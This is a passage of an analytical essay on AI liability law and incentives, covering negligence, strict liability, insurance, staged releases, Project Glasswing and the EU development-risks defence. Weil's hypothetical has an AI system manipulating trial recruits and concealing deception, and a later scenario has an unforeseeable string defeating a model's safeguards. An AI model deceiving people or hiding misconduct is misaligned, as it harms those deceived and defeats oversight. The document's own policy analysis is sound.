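The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one.

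Under negligence, the developer's choice of regime depends on what the court counts as reasonable care. If the advanced regime is enough, the developer buys it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic regime. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer does better to buy the basic regime, accept that it is negligent, and risk losing its $5 billion, which leaves the public less safe than the lower legal standard would.

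Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. The comprehensive regime costs the developer $200 million even if it is certain to win in court, while the basic regime costs $60 million even if it is certain to lose, so the basic regime is cheaper under any standard of care.

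The incentive to buy the advanced regime is also fragile, since it saves the developer only $10 million. If victims had less than an 80% chance of proving their case against a developer that used the basic regime, the basic regime would again be the cheapest. Anything that makes negligence hard to prove, such as the causation problem Weil describes, could therefore cancel the advantage.

A richer developer, with $40 billion in assets, would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, because its expected cost would be $240 million, compared with $250 million for the advanced regime and $410 million for the basic one. Under negligence, it would choose that regime only if the court required it. Negligence can therefore be the better rule for a developer that could pay only a small part of the damage, and strict liability for one that could pay more, especially if courts set the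 standard of care too low.

Ramakrishnan's argument works better for precautions that limit the size of a disaster. In another of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company was careful. If the company had $500 billion and the safer release gave it a 20% chance of winning a case it would otherwise lose, that choice would be worth an expected $1 billion. Its lawyers could use this argument with its managers, but they would have no comparable argument under strict liability.

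Neither rule does much to deter a company that is already close to insolvency. Suppose that rushing out a model would earn $100 million but carry a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. A company that could pay for all of the harm would expect to lose $200 million, so it would wait. A company with only $500 million left could lose no more than that under either rule, so it would expect to lose just $10 million and would release the model.

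These calculations also assume that managers take small chances of ruin seriously. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that managers tend to ignore such extreme costs, which would weaken the incentive to be careful under both rules.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary compensation cannot deter a disaster too large for the developer and its insurers to pay for. He would instead make the developer pay for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part, and they suffer terrible side effects. A court can compensate them, but the accident also shows that the system will deceive people to complete a task. A more sophisticated system might have hidden this until it could do much greater damage.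 Weil would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

This works only if such near misses are common enough. If there were 1,000 for every $200 billion disaster, courts could charge $200 million for each, and developers would face the full expected cost of the disaster. If there were only 10, the charge would have to be $20 billion, four times what the developer in Ramakrishnan's example owns. For that developer, the method needs at least 40 near misses per disaster. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

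A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation. If the trial participants received $5 million in compensation, a punitive award of $200 million would be very hard to defend.

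A developer might also prevent the near misses without reducing the danger behind them. For instance, it could train the system not to deceive people in clinical trials without making it more honest elsewhere. To address this problem, Weil would allow punitive damages only where the best ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. This condition is sensible, but a court would have to judge how the two dangers are related in a system that its own developer may not understand.

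### What insurance adds

Insurance can make more money available to victims than the developer has. Weil discussed requiring developers to insure the training and deployment of advanced AI in an early version of his Oregon article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that insurers would judge risk better than auditors chosen by developers, because insurers would lose their own money if they were wrong.

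Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, describes exclusions spreading through general liability and professional policies. Most insurers have not addressed AI in their policies, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Some start-ups, including Armilla AI and Testudo, are helping insurers to price AI risk and offer dedicated cover, as an employee of one of their competitors explains on the Institute for Law & AI's blog.

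Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI. Less is known publicly about the developers' own cover, but Anthropic disclosed some details when it filed to go public. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company warned investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay. Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes filling the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

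Even insurers that offer cover may not make developers safer. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) bases this argument on cyber insurance. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how often they happened and what they cost. Insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They usually judged a customer's security from a questionnaire that missed important technical details, and based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

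Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Victims may not know that a model was involved, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one failure could produce claims from all of them at once.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* views the same history more favorably, crediting insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. This requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which measures work best. Insurers seem able to spread safeguards that experts already recommend, but this is of limited use for frontier models because there are so few such safeguards for them. However, there are also few frontier developers, so an insurer could study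 each one much more closely than it could thousands of ordinary businesses.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off even if it made AI safer, because they could pay far more to insure against injury.

How insurers set premiums will matter as much as how much they cover. Suppose that, under strict liability, the law required the developer with $5 billion to buy another $35 billion of cover. If the premium reflected the developer's actual risk, the developer would choose the comprehensive safety regime, as one with $40 billion of its own would. If the premium were based on revenue, it would be the same under either regime, and the developer would go back to the basic one.

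## Whether liability makes a limited first release worthwhile

A limited first release can make releasing a model safer in two ways. The developer may discover a flaw while few people are exposed to it. Defenders, such as banks and software companies, may also have time to repair their systems before attackers can use the model. Liability affects these two benefits differently, because a developer can look for flaws in its own model but has to rely on other companies to repair their systems.

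### Learning from a pilot

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a finished model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm on full release. If the flaw exists, a pilot would cause $50 million of harm and have an 80% chance of revealing the flaw, which the developer could then fix at no cost. The pilot would also delay revenue, costing the developer $40 million.

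| | Immediate release | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm during the pilot | None | $5 million |
| Expected harm after full release | $100 million | $20 million |
| Cost of delay | None | $40 million |
| Total | $100 million | $65 million |

The pilot costs $40 million and prevents $75 million of expected harm. But a developer that expects to pay for only half of the harm would skip the pilot, because its expected cost would be $52.5 million with the pilot and $50 million with an immediate release. It will run the pilot only if it expects to pay for more than about 53% of the harm (40/75).

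A developer could easily expect to bear less than that. Some victims will fail to prove their case, and the development-risks defence, where it applies, excuses defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. A company with less than $550 million in assets would skip the pilot even if it were liable for everything, because it could not lose more than it owned. A rich company that was liable for everything would also skip the pilot if it put the chance of a flaw at 5% instead of 10%, because it would then expect the pilot to save only $37.5 million. The gap in legal coverage of private testing matters much less, since the 53% threshold would fall only to 50% if the developer owed nothing for harm during the pilot.

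Competition can also deter a developer from running the pilot. If customers would go to a rival during the pilot, the delay might cost the developer $80 million, and even full liability would not make the pilot worthwhile. Society would lose much less, because those customers would still get a model from the rival.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the same decision in a more general model. A single developer can sell its algorithm to everyone immediately or first test it on a limited number of users. If the test produces information, the developer and the public learn more about the harm the algorithm does, and the developer then decides whether to release or withdraw it.

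The chance that a test produces information is (μ/κ)^α, where μ is the number of testers and κ is the number that would make learning certain. Because α is less than 1, the first few testers add the most. If α is 0.5 and κ is 10,000, for example, 100 testers give a 10% chance and 2,500 give a 50% chance.

The economists first suppose that the developer must pay for all the harm its algorithm actually does to other people. If the developer and society agree about the risks, the developer makes the best choices for society about testing and release. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects to pay less for harm, so it immediately releases some algorithms that the regulator would have tested first and tests others on too many people. Full liability also fails if the developer cannot pay for the worst outcomes.

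Charging the developer in advance for expected harm does not resolve the disagreement, because the right charge would depend on the developer's private beliefs. Developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that the regulator limit the number of testers when the risk is uncertain enough, examine the results, and then approve or forbid full release. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without liability, and it still works when the developer has limited means. In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, however, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even for developers that could not pay for all the harm.

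The 2026 result depends partly on Guerreiro and colleagues defining the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, which makes a developer that disagrees wrong by assumption. If the developer knows much more than the regulator, letting the regulator decide could be worse than relying on liability. They accept that liability performs well when developers are better informed and disagreement is small. They also leave out fixed costs of testing, such as the $40 million delay in the pilot example.

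Testing is valuable in their model because the developer can still withdraw the algorithm afterwards. A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to finish the pilot before releasing them.

### Giving defenders a head start

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies the second benefit of a limited release. In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs the ones it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Policy sets how long the bank can use an AI model before others get it, and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for. Liability in this model therefore affects the bank's effort, not the AI developer's.

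Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it. A bank that is liable for more of the harm defends itself more, but an attacker who expects the vulnerabilities to disappear hurries to find one first. The extra defence can then cost more than the harm it prevents.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. The bank can buy extra defence for $6 million, and the attacker can search faster for $5 million. The table lists the expected harm from a breach, which equals the attacker's expected gain.

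| | Attacker searches slowly | Attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| No extra defence | $40 million | $43 million |
| Extra defence | $30 million | $36 million |

If the bank must pay for half of the harm, extra defence saves it at most $5 million, so it does not buy any. Hurrying would then gain the attacker only $3 million, so he searches slowly, and the expected harm is $40 million. If the bank must pay for all of the harm, extra defence is worth buying whatever the attacker does. Hurrying now gains the attacker $6 million, so he hurries. The expected harm falls to $36 million, but the bank has spent $6 million on extra defence, so the total cost is $42 million.

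If a head start lets the bank finish its repairs before the attacker gets the model, he has no reason to hurry. The same $6 million then reduces the expected harm to $30 million, for a total of $36 million, and full liability becomes better than half liability. Gans similarly finds that a longer head start never lowers the best level of liability, and that a long enough one makes full liability best.

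The head start also makes everyone else wait for the model. Suppose that in the example this delay loses society 5% of the value of broad access, and that withholding the model permanently would prevent all the harm. Withholding is best if broad access is worth less than about $38 million, a staged release if it is worth between $38 million and $80 million, and an immediate release if it is worth more. Gans finds the same three outcomes, and that a high value of broad access can justify both a shorter head start and weaker liability. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged release becomes the best choice in more situations, but the head start need not be longer.

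His policy results assume that the bank's software starts with few openings for an attacker, and that the attacker cannot get the model during the head start. The head start would end early if someone stole the model or a rival released an equally capable one.

Other models support the idea that attackers respond to defence. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender's spending on AI gives the attacker more reason to invest in AI too. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also finds that an attacker may at first try harder as defence improves, but that the chance of a successful attack does not rise. The danger in Gans's model is likewise that the bank overspends on defence, not that defence makes it less safe.

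*Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2016) is closer to product liability because it considers a liable software provider. A provider that must pay for all the damage spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. Lam finds that partial liability works better if the law also sets a minimum security standard.

Liability gives an AI developer little reason to release a model to defenders such as banks first. If an attacker uses a model to steal from a bank's customers, they know which bank lost their money but will rarely be able to prove which model the attacker used. The bank therefore faces most of the liability, even though the developer decides when the attacker can get the model.

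*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) suggests that developers might give defenders a head start anyway. In 80–95% of its simulated cases, an AI company would choose to give defenders early access to a model. Defenders need the time because they have to build and test a repair for a flaw, while an attacker only has to exploit it. The percentages are weak evidence about real companies because the simulation's inputs were estimates elicited from language models.

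### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a head start of this kind in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic had found Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for a broad release, and published a 244-page system card for it despite not intending to offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the project as an example of testing to learn about risks, but its stated goal was closer to the head start in Gans's model.

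The launch partners included Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. They could use the model only to defend their own programs and open-source ones. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of the model and another $4 million for open-source security groups. It gave access to more than 40 other organisations at launch and roughly 150 more in June.

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the named partners with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The partners more than doubled their disclosures of software vulnerabilities relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. This share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies.

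The share of vulnerabilities that were exploited fell because the partners disclosed many more flaws and attackers did not exploit the additional ones. That is good news, but the number exploited did not change, so Mosk does not show that attacks became rarer. He also had no data on whether users installed the fixes. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that a head start is wasted unless someone sorts the findings and gets the fixes to the people who need them. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them not yet disclosed.

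The project also favoured organisations that were already well protected. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* criticises it for giving early access mostly to large, well-known companies. GARP reports that Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said banks of all sizes were worried about getting access. Independent security researchers, who are paid for each flaw they report, did not get the model either. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This shift may have helped some of the companies that Anthropic left out.

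The exclusive period was short. In early June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with guardrails and a reduced ability to find vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief UK. The US government then imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, and later lifted them.

Anthropic has since made this division by user permanent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, its November 2026 announcement, describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. This arrangement limits who can most easily misuse the model, and unlike a pilot or a head start, it does not have to end in a general release.

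### Why Anthropic paused releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further and said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he said that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

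Liability was not among these reasons, and Amodei did not propose relying on it to slow other companies down. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for a ban on training or deploying models beyond certain capabilities unless safety improves too. These proposals are closer to the testing and approval that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

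Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for caution. The Financial Times' *Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* pointed out that Anthropic was short of computing power when it restricted Mythos, and that alarming stories about a model can attract customers and investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the November pause came 11 days after the company's stock market debut and that its shares rose on the news. If investors reward caution, a delay costs a developer less than the lost revenue suggests, so the developer would accept one under less pressure from liability.

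Anthropic's silence about liability is only weak evidence that liability played no part. If a company said it was holding back a model for fear of lawsuits, future claimants could quote that statement against it. Anthropic also warned investors about uninsured catastrophes, which suggests that it had at least considered the possibility of liability.

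## The development-risks defence

A pilot is most useful against flaws that nobody can find before people use the model. In Europe, a developer may not be liable for those flaws, because the development-risks defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. American courts discuss a similar question as "state of the art".

### The test in the two directives

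The EU's first product liability directive, adopted in 1985, made manufacturers liable without fault but included the development-risks defence in Article 7(e). A producer could avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when he put the product into circulation, "was not such as to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". Member states could remove the defence from their national law.

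Article 11 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (PLD) keeps the defence but changes it in two ways. First, it refers expressly to the "objective" state of knowledge. Second, a court may assess that knowledge during "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", as well as on the day the product went into circulation, which was the only date that counted under the 1985 test. The period of control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

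Under both directives, the manufacturer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable; proving that it was unpreventable does not help. In Europe, the employer of Weil's engineers could not use the defence, because the engineers already knew that their safeguards would probably fail. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

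### What counts as knowledge

The leading case on the 1985 wording is *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gave manufacturers a defence if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence because a company could defend itself by citing its industry's usual practice.

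The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, partly because no British court had yet applied the Act in a way that conflicted with the directive. But the court interpreted the defence more narrowly than the British wording suggests. Courts judge the producer against the most advanced knowledge anywhere, regardless of normal industry practice, and presume that the producer had it. A small company therefore cannot plead that it employed no scientists. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

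Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, used an example to explain when knowledge is accessible. Two researchers make the same discovery. One works in the United States and publishes in English in an international journal, while the other works in Manchuria and publishes in Chinese in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European manufacturer could be expected to know about the first paper but not the second. Tesauro also thought that a single scientist's warning could defeat the defence even if most experts disagreed with that scientist.

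The Manchurian exception is now very narrow for AI developers. Researchers post most of their work online, and a company that sells a model able to translate Chinese would struggle to argue that a paper in Chinese was inaccessible to it.

One paper can therefore end the defence for a whole industry. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4o gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after they trained it to write insecure code. A company that had sold a model with the same problem in January could have argued that nobody knew such narrow training could cause it. For a model sold in March, that argument would have been much weaker, whether or not the company's staff had read the paper.

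### Known risks that nobody can detect

A producer may know that a product can have a certain defect but be unable to tell which items have it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in London after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions could pass on a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. Scientists identified the virus in the late 1980s, but Britain did not start routine screening until September 1991. The authority argued that, before a test existed, it could not have discovered the defect in any particular bag of blood.

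Mr Justice Burton rejected the defence, holding that once a producer knows, or should know, that the defect exists in some of its products, it supplies them at its own risk. He also held that the infected blood was defective even though the authority could not have avoided the infections, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and nobody had told patients otherwise.

An Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result two years earlier in *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999). A patient caught HIV from blood given during heart surgery. The donor's infection was too recent for the available test to detect, and experts knew that this could happen. The court found the blood defective but accepted the development-risks defence.

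Burton's interpretation fits the purpose of strict liability better. A factory often knows that one bottle in a million will have an invisible crack. If it were excused because it couldn't tell which one, the victims who most need liability without fault would lose their cases. But the wording also allows the Dutch court's reading, since "the defect" could mean the fault in the particular item that injured the claimant. Burton's ruling does not bind courts in other countries.

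### American law on unknowable dangers

The Supreme Court of New Jersey went furthest in holding companies liable for dangers they could not have known about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos-related diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them. The companies replied that when they sold the asbestos, nobody could have known how dangerous it was to these workers. The court ruled that this was no defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades ago would confuse a jury. It also observed that what scientists know about a danger depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research. Companies that have to pay for hazards they failed to discover have a reason to look for them.

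Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. Carol Feldman's teeth had turned grey after she took a tetracycline antibiotic as a child. The court held that a drug company has to warn only about dangers that it knew or could have known about. However, it required the company to prove that the information had been unavailable, because a manufacturer is better placed than a patient to know what its field had learned.

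California reached a similar position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), which concerned a shipyard electrician exposed to asbestos. The Supreme Court of California allowed a manufacturer to present evidence that the best scientific knowledge available when it made and sold the product could not have revealed the danger. The rule remains stricter than negligence in that, if the danger was knowable, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that a reasonable manufacturer would not have warned of it.

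Most states now take roughly this view of warnings, and the 1998 Restatement likewise limits design and warning claims to foreseeable risks. Hawaii is an exception, since its Supreme Court refused to admit state-of-the-art evidence in strict liability cases in *Johnson v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1987). A Californian claimant may do better to plead an unknown flaw as a design defect than as a failure to warn, because under *Barker* juries judge a design in hindsight.

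For AI, the main difference between Europe and most of the United States may be who has to prove what was knowable. The Restatement puts that burden on the claimant, while the PLD and *Feldman* put it on the company. An injured user has no record of what a developer tested, so she would often lose a case under the Restatement that she would win under the PLD or *Feldman*.

### A flaw that only the developer's tests revealed

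Suppose a developer invents a new test and finds that its model begins to encourage self-harm in conversations that last several hours. The developer releases the model without publishing the test or the result, and a user harms himself after such a conversation.

The developer might argue that its finding was not accessible to the scientific world. *A v National Blood Authority* gives this some support, because Burton suggested there that unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory might be as inaccessible as the Manchurian journal. But the accessibility limit exists to protect companies that could not have read the research. This developer had already discovered the defect itself, so a court would almost certainly decide that it could have done so.

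A rival whose model had the same flaw could make the argument more successfully, at least until somebody published the finding. When a developer reports a new kind of failure in its system card, it therefore makes the defence harder for every other developer to use, which gives them a reason to check their own models.

A developer gains nothing under this standard by refusing to run a test that others have published, because the court considers what anyone could have discovered. The defence creates a worse incentive when no suitable test exists yet. A developer that invents one and finds a flaw loses the defence, but if it had never tried, it could have argued that the flaw was undiscoverable.

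### A familiar kind of failure with an unforeseeable trigger

Suppose someone discovers that a meaningless string of characters makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and a person who uses the string injures others. Nobody could have predicted that string, though every frontier developer knows that users find ways around a model's safeguards.

Burton's reasoning would defeat the defence because the developer knew that such triggers existed and sold the model anyway, just as the blood authority knew that some of its blood was infected. Under the Dutch court's reasoning, the developer might escape liability because no available test could have found this trigger.

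The comparison with blood has a weakness, because infected bags differed from clean ones, whereas copies of a model are identical. The outcome also depends on how broadly a court describes the known risk. If knowing that AI models sometimes behave unexpectedly is enough to defeat the defence, it is practically worthless for AI. In the blood case, the known risk was that transfusions could transmit a certain kind of hepatitis, which is much more specific. Knowing that odd strings can defeat this type of safeguard is about as specific as that, while knowing that training can have surprising effects is too general to be comparable.

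A claimant may be able to avoid the problem by treating the unpredictability itself as the defect. The explanatory memorandum to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Germany's bill to implement the PLD, says that if a manufacturer designs a product that keeps learning after release so that it can develop unexpected or dangerous behaviour, a court should take this into account in deciding whether the product is defective. Developers know that their models are unpredictable, so they could not call that defect undiscoverable.

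The dispute would then be about whether the model was defective at all. People expect blood to be free of viruses, but few informed users expect a chatbot's safeguards to be perfect. The injured person, though, may never have used the chatbot or accepted its weaknesses.

### A flaw discovered while the model is running

The new reference to the manufacturer's control matters most for hosted models. Suppose a developer launches a model in January, both as a hosted service and as a free download that promotes its paid products. In June, university researchers publish a method that reveals a dangerous flaw that nobody could have found before. The flaw, which the developer has not fixed, injures three people.

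| Victim | Version of the model | Date of injury | Defence under the 1985 test | Defence under the PLD, as the German government reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Hosted | March | Yes | Yes |
| Britta | Hosted | July | Yes | No |
| Clara | Downloaded | July | Yes | Yes, if the developer no longer controlled the copy |

Under the 1985 test, if it applied to such a model, only the knowledge available in January would count. The German government reads the PLD to mean that, if the manufacturer still controls the product when the injury happens, the court looks at what people could have discovered on that day. The memorandum concludes that a manufacturer with continuing control has to follow scientific developments and fix defects as they become discoverable. It calls this an *Obliegenheit*, a duty in German law that nobody can sue a company to perform. A company that neglects it suffers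 a legal disadvantage, in this case the loss of the defence.

A developer could object that Article 11 exempts a manufacturer if the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on the market *or* during the period of control, which might allow the developer to rely on the state of knowledge in January. The German reading is more convincing, though only the Court of Justice can settle the point. On the developer's reading, the reference to control would add nothing for claimants, even though Article 7 also uses the end of the manufacturer's control as the relevant moment for judging whether a product is defective.

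The rule gives the developer no grace period. If Britta was injured the day after the researchers published, the flaw was already discoverable, even if fixing it would have taken a month. A cautious developer might have to suspend the model until the flaw is fixed.

The comparison between Britta and Clara is awkward for safety policy. A developer that hosts its model remains exposed to liability for risks that scientists discover after release. One that publishes the weights may be able to have its model judged only on what was known at release, even though it can no longer withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It would have to persuade the court that it could not supply updates, which may be difficult if it regularly publishes improved versions.

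### Protecting innovation or ignorance

Supporters of the defence argue that liability cannot make a company guard against a danger that nobody can know about, and only makes the product more expensive or keeps it off the market. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden and Germany chose to keep the defence to preserve incentives for innovation and keep insurance prices predictable. Insurers can estimate how often a known defect will occur, but they have no data on a defect that nobody has imagined.

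The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, studied these effects for the European Commission. Its *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* (2004) favoured keeping the defence. It concluded that the defence encourages innovation by letting companies spend money on research instead of insurance, and that it probably helped keep liability costs stable. Without the defence, companies in high-technology industries would struggle to find affordable cover for unknown risks.

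The insurance argument has become more relevant to AI now that many insurers are excluding AI from their policies. The innovation argument is harder to assess. Finland has excluded the defence since the early 1990s and Nokia still became the world's largest maker of mobile phones, but one company is weak evidence, especially since phones have caused few injuries of a kind nobody foresaw. Drug companies and AI developers face a greater risk of liability for unforeseen harm.

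Critics reply that companies can guard against dangers they cannot yet identify by paying for research, selling to fewer people, or waiting. A pilot is one such precaution, because its purpose is to expose flaws that nobody has thought of. The court in *Beshada* made the same point about research, reasoning that ignorance of a danger is partly the result of earlier spending decisions.

*Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1998) examines whether courts should judge a product by what people have learned since the company sold it. Simple arithmetic suggests that this hindsight test need not push companies into wasteful precautions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm, and a safeguard against the flaw costs $150 million. The safeguard is not worth buying in advance, because it costs more than the $100 million of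 harm it would be expected to prevent. If the flaw turns out to exist, the safeguard will look worthwhile in hindsight, and the company will have to pay the $1 billion. But the company knows this beforehand, and its expected payment of $100 million is still less than the price of the safeguard, so it sensibly does without it.

Hindsight liability thus need not distort the choice of precautions, as long as damages equal the harm, but it does make the product less profitable. A developer will not release the model if it is worth only $80 million to them. Whether that is a good result depends on how much other people would have gained from the model. Ramakrishnan raised the same point as an objection to strict liability in general.

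The incentive to do research also depends on how soon lawsuits follow. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so the managers who decided how much to spend on research had usually retired before anyone sued. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as cyberattacks and suicides, would follow within months of a release. Hindsight liability should therefore influence AI developers more than it influenced asbestos companies, although it would have little influence on a developer that could not pay for the harm.

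### Who gains from learning early

In the earlier example of a model that might have a hidden flaw, a pilot cost the developer $40 million in delay and reduced expected harm from $100 million to $25 million. The defence's effect depends on whether a court would consider a flaw "discoverable" if only a pilot could have revealed it. The table covers the case where the developer can pay for all the harm and victims can prove every other part of their claim.

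| Rule | Developer's expected cost, immediate release | Developer's expected cost, pilot first | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $100 million | $65 million | Pilot |
| Defence, and a pilot counts as a way to discover the flaw | $100 million | $40 million | Pilot |
| Defence, and only what people already knew counts | $0 | $40 million | Immediate release |

In the last row, the defence means that the developer would owe nothing for the flaw, so it would have no reason to spend $40 million on a pilot looking for the flaw. The people whom the flaw might injure would gain $75 million from the pilot, but they do not decide whether to run it.

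The middle row gives the opposite result. A developer that skips the pilot is liable because it could have discovered the flaw. One that runs the pilot and finds nothing keeps the defence for any flaws it missed. The pilot then saves the developer $60 million, compared with $35 million without the defence. It would be worth running as long as the developer expected to pay for at least a little over 40% of the harm after an immediate release. Without the defence, that threshold would be about 53%.

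The text of the directives partly supports the middle row, because the court has to consider whether the defect "could be discovered", and a pilot is a familiar way of discovering defects. But taken to its limit, this interpretation would abolish the defence, because a company can discover almost any flaw by letting enough people use the product. A court could avoid this by asking whether the company should reasonably have run a pilot, and how large a one. That would bring back the question of reasonable care, which the Court of Justice had tried to keep out of the defence.

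Rivals also benefit from a pilot if the developer publishes what it learned, because they can fix the same flaw without paying for a pilot of their own. The developer may still be running older models with that flaw. Once the pilot has revealed it, the developer can no longer call the flaw undiscoverable in those models either, so it must fix them, withdraw them or pay for the harm they do from then on. This is one of the new rule's best effects for users of the older models, but it could discourage a developer with many such users from examining a new model too closely.

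### Where the member states stand

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the PLD into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in late summer. Twelve others had drafts and seven had taken early steps. The firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

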